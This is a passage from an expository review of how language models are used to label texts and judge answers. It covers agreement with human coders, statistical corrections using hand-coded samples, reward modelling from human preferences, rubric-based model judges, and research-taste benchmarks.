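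Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, not from faults specific to models. Their experiment with a revised codebook supports this, since most of the models' labels moved closer to the authors' when the rules were clearer. But a text can be difficult without being ambiguous. The sarcastic post about exam results has one sensible reading, and most models missed it. When people and models both have trouble with a text, somebody still has to decide whether it has two defensible labels or one that is easy to miss.

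The researchers also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study. The crowdworkers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the authors or the models, but they agreed with the authors less than the models did. This gives researchers good reason to prefer a capable model to an untrained crowd for tasks like these.

The study shows that recent models can code about as consistently as careful doctoral students who see a codebook for the first time, but not that models equal a trained team. The authors coded without training, a pilot or discussion, because they wanted people and models to have the same written information. Their average alpha of 0.61 on the better tasks is below even the lenient threshold of 0.67.

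### How much checking researchers do

In *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), Desai, Card and Jacobs searched eight leading journals for studies that used a model to measure a social concept. They found 27 among 2,143 papers from 2022 to late 2025. These studies contained 50 measurement tasks, most of which contributed to a paper's main analysis.

For 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers did not define the concept. In one prompt, they asked the model whether a post was offensive and told it to answer 1 or 0, without defining "offensive". Only four tasks had prompts with detailed rules for what to include and exclude. The labels from the other prompts may still be sensible, but the researchers left the choice of concept to the model.

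The papers reported no validation for eight tasks. Where researchers checked the labels, they usually compared them with a standard that was itself uncertain. For six tasks, they did not report how often the people who produced the standard agreed with each other. In one case, human coders had labelled only 50 of 68,000 posts, which is too few to test a rare category.

### How the choice of model can change a conclusion

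A small error rate can produce a false finding if the errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose two forums have 5,000 posts each, and 10% of the posts in both are threats. A model misreads the first forum's slang and marks 3% of that forum's harmless posts as threats, but labels every other post correctly. It labels more than 98% of all posts correctly, yet it finds threats in 12.7% of posts in the first forum and 10% in the second. This difference would be highly significant on a standard test. A model that read the slang correctly would find no difference, so the conclusion depends on which model the researcher chooses.

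Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks from published datasets, with at least five prompts for each task, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one the original labels gave. The error rate was about 31% for the most capable models and 50% for the smallest, compared with about 62% for conclusions drawn at random. Missing a real difference was a more common error than finding a false one.

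"Hacking" here means getting a wrong result through the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intends it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. This is not very surprising, since there were around 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests at the usual 5% level would almost always yield a false positive. But readers of a published paper see only the combination its authors chose to report. In 68.3% of the cases with a real difference, at least one combination showed the difference in the opposite direction.

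The 31% figure partly reflects how fragile significance tests are. The error rate approached 70% for results close to the significance threshold, where a new sample of human labels might also have changed the conclusion. The models tested, up to GPT-4o, are now old. Better labels reduce the risk, but Baumann and colleagues found that even highly accurate models could lead to wrong conclusions, as in the example of the two forums. They recommend choosing the model and prompt before seeing the results, registering that choice publicly, and reporting every combination tried.

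### Correcting the total with a hand-coded sample

A random sample of human labels can correct a model's average error, even if nobody knows what causes it. The true share of positive texts equals the share that the model labels positive minus the amount by which the model overstates it:

true share = model's share − (model's share − true share)

The researcher knows what share of the whole collection the models label positive, and can estimate from the sample how much that share differs from the share people would label positive. Suppose models label 30% of 10,000 texts positive. On 500 of those texts drawn at random, the models label 31% positive and people label 25% positive. The models overstate the share by about 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 30 − (31 − 25) = 24%.

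The correction takes one point off the people's 25% because the sample was slightly unusual. It contained 31% model positives, compared with 30% in the whole collection, so it probably had a few too many real positives as well.

This method is called prediction-powered inference, and Halterman and Keith's 2025 paper adapts it to codebooks and language models. The approximate 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

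1.96 × √(*V*₁/*N* + *V*₂/*n*)

where *N* is the number of texts with model labels, *n* is the number with human labels, *V*₁ is the variance of the model's labels, and *V*₂ is the variance of the difference between the model's label and the human one. Suppose that in the sample the model alone said Yes to 8% of texts and the people alone said Yes to 2%. Then *V*₂ is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.096, and the interval is 24% plus or minus 2.9 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 25% plus or minus 3.8 points. To reach the same precision without the model, people would have to code nearly 900 texts.

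A poor model can make the estimate less precise. If 20% of the texts were labeled Yes only by the model and 14% only by people, the estimate would still be 24%, but the margin would grow to about 5.2 points. The researcher would do better to ignore the model and use the human labels.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) extends the idea to regressions, under the name design-based supervised learning. In a simple version, each text receives a corrected value:

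corrected value = model label + (human label − model label) / *p*

Here *p* is the text's chance of selection for human coding, and texts outside the sample keep the model's label. In the example *p* is 1/20, so every correction counts 20 times. A text that the model marks 1 and a person marks 0 gets a value of −19. That value makes no sense as a label, but the average over all 10,000 texts is again 24%. Researchers can use the same values in a regression to test whether threats are more common in one forum. The chance of selection can vary between texts, provided the researchers know it for each text. A team could hand-code more of the posts that look like threats, as long as every other post has some chance of selection.

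The method corrects totals and comparisons, not individual labels. A developer who trains a classifier on the 10,000 model labels will still train it on the model's mistakes, because the estimate of 24% doesn't identify which positive labels are wrong. The 500 human labels are more useful to that developer as a test set.

The human sample still limits precision as well. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections brought false positives down to the usual rate but raised the rate of missed differences by as much as 60 percentage points. Researchers who mainly want to avoid false discoveries may accept that tradeoff, but those who must not miss a real difference need more human labels or a better model.

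### When the human labels are doubtful

The correction assumes that the human labels are correct. Suppose the models were right that 31% of the sample was positive, but the human coders missed a fifth of the positives and recorded 25%. The same calculation would then change a nearly correct estimate of 30% to an incorrect 24%. The interval would not reflect this error, because it accounts only for sampling error.

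An incomplete codebook has the same effect even if the coders make no mistakes. Suppose a political scientist wants to count peaceful protests, but the codebook doesn't mention violence. Experts who follow it will count riots too, and the correction will adjust the model's total to match theirs. In simulations, Halterman and Keith found that neither a more accurate model nor a statistical correction removed this bias.

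*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second correction for coders' ordinary mistakes. Coders label a random sample, and an adjudicator then labels a random part of it. Suppose the adjudicator checks 100 of the 500 texts and labels 29% of them positive, while the coders had labeled 26% of the same texts positive. In the simplest version, the researcher adds the three-point difference to the 24% estimate and gets 27%. The adjudicator can concentrate on texts that divided the coders, but each text on which they agreed must also have a known chance of review. In simulations, this method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone. The method makes the estimate match what the adjudicator would have found, so the result still depends on the adjudicator's reading of the codebook.

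Some texts may have no single correct label for an adjudicator to find. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range for these cases. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 texts are clearly positive, 7,200 are clearly negative and 800 could reasonably be either. The share of positives is 20% if all the ambiguous texts count as negative and 28% if they all count as positive, so this range covers every way of labeling them.

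To find the ambiguous texts without reading all 10,000, the researcher has several models label everything and provisionally treats their disagreement as a sign of ambiguity. People then judge a random sample, and the researcher corrects the provisional figures in the same way as before. If the models disagree on 8% of the texts but people find 11% ambiguous, the range widens from 8 percentage points to 11. The correction is needed because models with the same training may agree on a text that has two good readings.

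The basic version of these bounds assumes that the labels on the clear texts are right, so it doesn't protect against a mistake that models and people share. Nakamura and colleagues also advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible, because failing to flag such texts makes the range too narrow. For a loosely defined concept, the range may be too wide to be useful, in which case the researcher will have to go back to the codebook.

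## Human feedback, rubrics and model judges

Chatbot developers also need labels for how good an answer is. They usually get these labels by having people choose the better of two answers or having a model grade an answer against written criteria. Both methods resemble coding with a codebook. But two people can prefer different answers without either making a mistake, so low agreement doesn't always mean bad instructions or careless coders.

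### From comparisons to a reward

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked several answers to each request, and the researchers turned each ranking into pairs of answers. They used the pairs to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer to a request a numerical score. They then used reinforcement learning to make the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

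The contractors did not supply the numbers. Training derives them from the choices, using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that a coder chooses A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

Here *r*A and *r*B are the rewards of the two answers. If they are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%, and if A's reward is higher by 2.20, it is 90%. The gap between the rewards is the log-odds of choosing A, so 2.20 is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1. Training adjusts the rewards until the gaps fit the choices in the data as closely as possible.

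Most parts of the content analyst's protocol have a counterpart:

| Part of the protocol | People compare answers | A model grades answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coding unit | Two answers to one request | One answer and one criterion |
| Codebook | Instructions on what makes an answer better | A rubric or written policy |
| Coder | A contractor, expert or user | A language model |
| Agreement | How often people choose the same answer | How often the model matches people, and itself when run again |
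| Reconciliation | A vote, or the reward model's averaging over similar pairs | A formula that adds up points |

The match is weakest for reconciliation. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, so the team usually had no disagreement to resolve. The reward model averages over people's differences, and nobody decides whether it should. Suppose 60% of people prefer a two-line answer about why bread fails to rise, and 40% prefer one that explains the chemistry. The short answer gets a reward 0.41 higher, and a chatbot that maximises reward will give it to everyone. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the developer has collected descriptive labels and used them as a prescriptive rule.

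The developer could instead tell coders to prefer the short answer unless the user asks for an explanation. A coder can then apply the rule incorrectly, and agreement statistics can again be used to test the written instructions. But the labels now measure whether an answer follows the developer's rule, so the developer would need a separate survey to find out whether users like the result.

### What flipped labels do to the reward

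Some choices are simply mistakes, as when a coder misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button. If a share *p* of people truly prefer answer A and a random share *f* of labels are flipped, the share of labels that favour A is

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

With *p* at 90% and *f* at 15%, this is 0.765 + 0.015, or 78%. The learned log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.27. The loss is larger for clearer preferences:

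| True share preferring A | Share in the labels | True log-odds | Learned log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 78% | 2.20 | 1.27 |
| 99% | 84% | 4.60 | 1.68 |

Random flips don't change the order of the answers, so a developer who only needs to know which answer is better can tolerate many of them. But they shrink the gap between a somewhat worse answer and a terrible one. The 99% preference is 2.40 stronger than the 90% preference in the true log-odds, but only 0.41 stronger in the learned log-odds.

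The size of the gap matters during reinforcement learning because developers usually also penalise the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. In the standard version, the best compromise between reward and penalty multiplies the original odds of giving A instead of B by exp(gap/*β*), where *β* is the strength of the penalty. If the odds start out even and *β* is 0.5, the chatbot gives the worse answer about 1% of the time with a gap of 2.20 and about 7% of the time with a gap of 1.27. Lowering *β* could offset the smaller gap for one pair of answers but not for all of them, because the flips shrink the gaps unequally.

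A developer who knows the flip rate can reverse the calculation: (0.78 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.90. Agreement between coders doesn't reveal the rate, though. Two coders who compare the same answers will agree about 66% of the time whether 90% of people prefer A and 15% of labels are flipped, or 78% prefer A and nobody makes mistakes. A stability test can distinguish the two cases. People with settled preferences who make no mistakes will repeat all their choices, while those who flip 15% of their labels at random will repeat only about 75%.

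Flips that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. Suppose 60% of people would prefer a short, correct answer if they read carefully, but a fifth of them hurry and choose a longer one because it looks thorough. If nobody makes the opposite mistake, only 48% of the labels favour the short answer, and the reward model learns to score the long one higher. If a fifth of all labels were flipped at random instead, 56% would still favour the short answer.

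### What developers disclose about their coders

Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors with a screening test that included how well their rankings and judgements of sensitive content matched the researchers' own. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed on 77.3%. With two options, these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The second group's figure suggests that the agreement didn't depend on selecting people who thought like the researchers.

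Later datasets have higher agreement figures, but these are harder to interpret. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes an open dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, with 10,681 requests and two rated answers to each. Initial agreement tended to be low. The team collected ratings from up to five coders per answer but kept only the three that agreed most. The team's supplier also had people review each rating at least twice, and removed the work of coders whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. After these steps, weighted kappa for helpfulness reached 0.706.

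That figure describes only the ratings that were kept, so it is weak evidence that new coders would give the same ones. If five people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three would give the same answer, so keeping the three answers that agree most would produce perfect agreement from random labels. The effect is smaller on a scale with more points, but it still raises the figure. The selection may well improve the ratings by removing careless work. It may also remove sincere but unusual opinions, and *HelpSteer2* acknowledges that differences can come from individual preference as well as from misunderstanding.

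*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of only 0.389 for HelpSteer2, with three to five coders for each pair of answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one is for ratings of single answers and the other is for preferences between two. Still, 0.389 is probably a better guide to what a new coder would do. Developers who filter their labels should report agreement before and after filtering, and how many labels they removed.

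*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which adds direct comparisons to the same data, instructed coders to concentrate on the substance of an answer. The coders also explained their choices in writing, and a language model sorted the explanations by the factors they mentioned. About 90% mentioned helpfulness, correctness or a related quality, 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic factors such as agreement with the user. The paper presents these figures as a sign that the guidance worked. They are good evidence that coders knew what was expected of them, but weaker evidence about what influenced them, because someone who has just read that style shouldn't matter is unlikely to give it as a reason.

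*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) extends the series to more than 40,000 comparisons, with tasks that include programming and science and are written in several languages. Agreement needs to be reported separately for each kind of task, because annotators can run code to check whether it works but have no such test for the tone of a condolence letter.

### Why people choose different answers

*Diverging Preferences* also examined MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers with four labels each. Preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs, and weighted kappa was 0.268. Mistakes alone could produce that much disagreement. Four coders who shared every preference but each mislabeled 12% of pairs would split about as often. Researchers have to look at the disputed pairs to find out why people disagreed.

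The paper sorts the causes of disagreement into four groups: unclear requests, the style of the answers, refusals and plain errors. It attributes most disagreements to causes such as unclear requests and style, which conflicts with the usual assumption that disagreement is noise. Each group requires a different response from the developer.

A user who asks for "a short history of Georgia" may mean the country or the US state. If one answer covers the country and the other covers the state, coders can only guess which the user wanted, and retraining them won't help. The developer can add the missing context, drop the pair of answers, or include a third answer that asks the user what they meant.

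Style includes length and formatting. If the developer wants one house style, the instructions should state it. Otherwise it makes more sense to keep each coder's choices, so that a model can learn who prefers what, or at least that neither answer is clearly better.

Whether a model should refuse a request is a question of policy. Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and one answer explains while the other refuses. Coders may disagree about which is better because they weigh safety and usefulness differently. A developer who leaves the choice to individual coders gives up control of an important decision, and would do better to write a rule with borderline examples. Coders also need a way to reject both answers when neither follows the rule.

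The content analyst's usual tools were made for plain errors. Training, repeated items and a second coder can all reduce these errors, and averaging will remove much of the remaining error if it is random.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) presents a broader scheme that traces disagreement to the data, the task or the coders, and separates systematic from random variation in each. It also describes how these sources interact. For example, coders from different social groups may read an ambiguous sentence differently, so their disagreement comes from both the wording and the coders.

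### Grading with rubrics and written policies

A developer can also write down what makes an answer good and have a model judge answers by those criteria. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) gave a language model pairs of answers with a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful one, and used its choices to train a reward model. The principles serve as a short codebook. In Laux and colleagues' terms, they are standards rather than rules, so the judging model fills in most of the detail.

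Rubrics break the judgement into small questions. A rubric for a question about chest pain might award 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and subtract 8 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. An answer that did the first and last of these would score 2 out of a possible 15. People may agree perfectly about which criteria an answer meets and still disagree about the weights, which an agreement statistic for the criteria doesn't measure.

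*HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, uses this method on 5,000 health conversations, with criteria from 262 physicians. A language model, GPT-4.1, judges whether an answer meets each criterion. To check the model, the team had physicians make the same judgments for a set of general criteria. The model's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was about 0.71 against the physicians' labels, and it scored higher than the average physician in five of seven subject areas. It was therefore about as good a coder as a typical physician in the study, though at 0.71 it still disagreed with the physicians' labels on many decisions. The check did not cover the much larger number of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

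Model judges are often very consistent, but this is little evidence that they are right. Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, had four models score 122 short patient summaries by medical students. The rubric had six items, such as whether the facts were accurate and how well the student had narrowed down the possible diagnoses. Each model scored every summary five times under each of four prompts. Two of the models gave these results:

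| Model and prompt | Agreement between its own runs (Fleiss's kappa) | Exact match with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, rubric only | 1.00 | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with explained examples | 0.99 | 71% |
| Mistral Large, rubric only | 0.66 | 76% |
| Mistral Large, with explained examples | 0.80 | 77% |

With only the rubric, Claude gave the same scores every time but matched the experts much less often than Mistral Large, whose scores varied. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well match experts more often.

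Another of the study's measures overstates how stable the models are in ordinary use. The intraclass correlation, which measures the consistency of numerical scores, was at least 0.88 for every model, but that figure is for the average of five runs. The lowest value implies a correlation of only about 0.59 for a single run, which is the relevant figure when a system scores each student's summary once.

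The expert scores came from two people who practised on 25 summaries, scored all of them independently and then settled their differences by discussion. This follows the protocol well. Whether the best model's 77% is good depends on how often the two experts matched before the discussion. If they matched on 80% of scores, the model is nearly as consistent with them as they were with each other, but if they matched on 95%, it is far behind.

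Stadler and colleagues emphasise Gwet's AC1 and a related coefficient that gives partial credit for near misses, because most answers to some items were the same. For example, most of the summaries were factually accurate. The best overall average was 0.85. As with Anna and Ben's rare threats, a high AC1 for factual accuracy may be weak evidence that the model catches the few summaries with mistakes, which a teacher would most want to find.

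The study also shows why a model judge needs a pilot test. In early trials, Claude Sonnet 4 and the small model Mistral 7B confused the patient's case with the student's summary of it. Repeated runs would not have exposed this error, because the models made it consistently. The fix included clearer separators in the prompt.

### Judging research proposals

Rubrics work best when a task breaks down into small, checkable questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task that doesn't break down this way. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

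Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged 135 proposals a model had written in response to 45 questions. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They treated that researcher's choice as the correct answer.

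Researchers who compared two proposals for the same question initially chose the same one 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all levels of confidence. For judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher only with the two who had been in the other discussion, so people who had persuaded each other could not inflate this figure. The 68% describes 65 of the 353 comparisons, so the benchmark covers only the minority of cases on which somebody felt sure.

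The discussion transcripts show why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues report the causes and the share of disagreements due to each, and the last column lists a possible response to each cause.

| Cause | Share | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Discussion or a second reading |
| The text confused both | 6% | Rewrite the proposal |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Add a rule to the rubric |
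| One did not know relevant earlier work | 9% | Supply it, or choose a specialist |
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% | Run an experiment, or record both forecasts |
| Different weights on importance, novelty and feasibility | 21% | Score these separately and state the weights |
| Other reasons | 19% | |

Better materials or better-informed coders could resolve the disagreements that come from the first four causes, which account for 37% of the total. The codebook can't resolve differences over facts, because nobody knows the answers yet, and it could resolve differences over how much weight to give each consideration only by imposing somebody's priorities.

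The answers counted as correct are one person's opinions, so even an ideal judge would not score 100%. If each pair has a truly better proposal and researchers make independent mistakes, 77% agreement implies each researcher is right about 87% of the time. An ideal judge would then score about 87%, and a score of 60% would mean the model was right about 64% of the time.

The test is also small, with only 92 pairs. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would have been a roughly even chance that at least one would score 60% or more. Averaging over two prompts and both orders of the proposals reduces the role of luck, and Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it used more reasoning, which suggests some real ability. The other 18 models, including several released after Fable 5, all scored within two standard deviations of chance.

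Some of the models' mistakes resemble those of badly trained coders. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The rubric told judges not to concentrate on how well a proposal answered the original question, but the models did anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared a question, though there were only 18 such pairs.

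Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that in *TASTE* the researchers could discuss the proposals, while the models worked alone. They also calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, which is little time to form a considered opinion. This weakens the benchmark as a test of sound judgement more than as a test of whether models can predict what researchers will say.

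*IdeaTaste* (2026) measures research judgement differently, by testing whether models anticipate which problems and methods a research community later chooses. Matching those choices is not a standard of scientific merit, as the paper notes, since a proposal that nobody pursued may still have been good. However, experts who did not know the source of the proposals judged the models' unmatched ideas less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers, so a difference in taste doesn't fully explain the gap.

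### Evaluation as social science measurement

The two benchmarks are both presented as measures of research taste, but one defines it as agreement with experienced researchers and the other as the ability to anticipate a field's choices. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such differences are typical of how developers evaluate generative AI, and that the remedy is to treat evaluation as social science measurement. They adapt Adcock and Collier's four levels, and argue that machine-learning researchers often go from a vague concept to a measuring instrument without explicitly defining the concept.

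Wallach and colleagues' main example is a chatbot that produces text demeaning to social groups. The evaluator chooses the groups and lists observable patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. Coders then count each pattern in the chatbot's answers, and a formula adds up the counts. Wallach and colleagues recommend pilot studies, coder training, and guidelines with examples and counterexamples, so this stage is very close to the content analyst's protocol.

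They think most is missing at the earlier stage. A colleague might notice that the list omits slurs, and disabled people might point out that it omits calling somebody "inspirational" for being disabled. Coders could agree perfectly on every listed pattern without revealing either gap. People who can't read code can still challenge the definition if it is written out separately from the software and the scoring code.

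Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, give only general definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped to build them had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation counts. Concepts that sound more technical have the same problem. For example, anyone measuring how often a model repeats its training data has to decide whether a match of 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) is enough or whether it takes 50, and whether a translation counts.

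Wallach and colleagues also want evaluators to collect several kinds of evidence about validity. Scores for demeaning text should be similar to those from another sound measure of the same concept but differ from scores for text that is merely hostile. Evaluators should also consider the consequences of using the scores, such as a filter that might block advice a disabled user requested about their own life.

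Wallach and colleagues address the objection that developers already check their instruments against labelled data. They reply that this tests only a narrow kind of validity, and the earlier examples of health costs and mugshots support their reply. They also address the complaint that the framework takes too much work, arguing that anyone who already thinks about their assumptions will find it easy to write them down. That is true of the definitions but less true of the rest of the framework, since recruiting affected groups, running pilots and comparing several instruments all cost money.

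A stronger objection is that some evaluations don't need much of the framework. If a developer wants to know whether a model can prove a theorem, a proof checker can verify the proof without a coder interpreting anything. Wallach and colleagues include mathematical reasoning among their contested concepts, and they are right that scores on school problems and research problems measure different things. But a developer who cares only about finished proofs can report how many the model produced and leave "reasoning" undefined. The framework is most useful when a developer makes a claim broader than the task, such as concluding from a set of graded conversations that a chatbot is safe or helpful.

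The paper argues from examples and analogies, such as the separation of design from implementation in computer engineering. It doesn't compare evaluations done with and without the framework, and it concedes that better measurements won't necessarily lead to better systems. A fair trial would give two teams the same concept and budget, have only one use the framework, and see whose scores better predicted later users' complaints.
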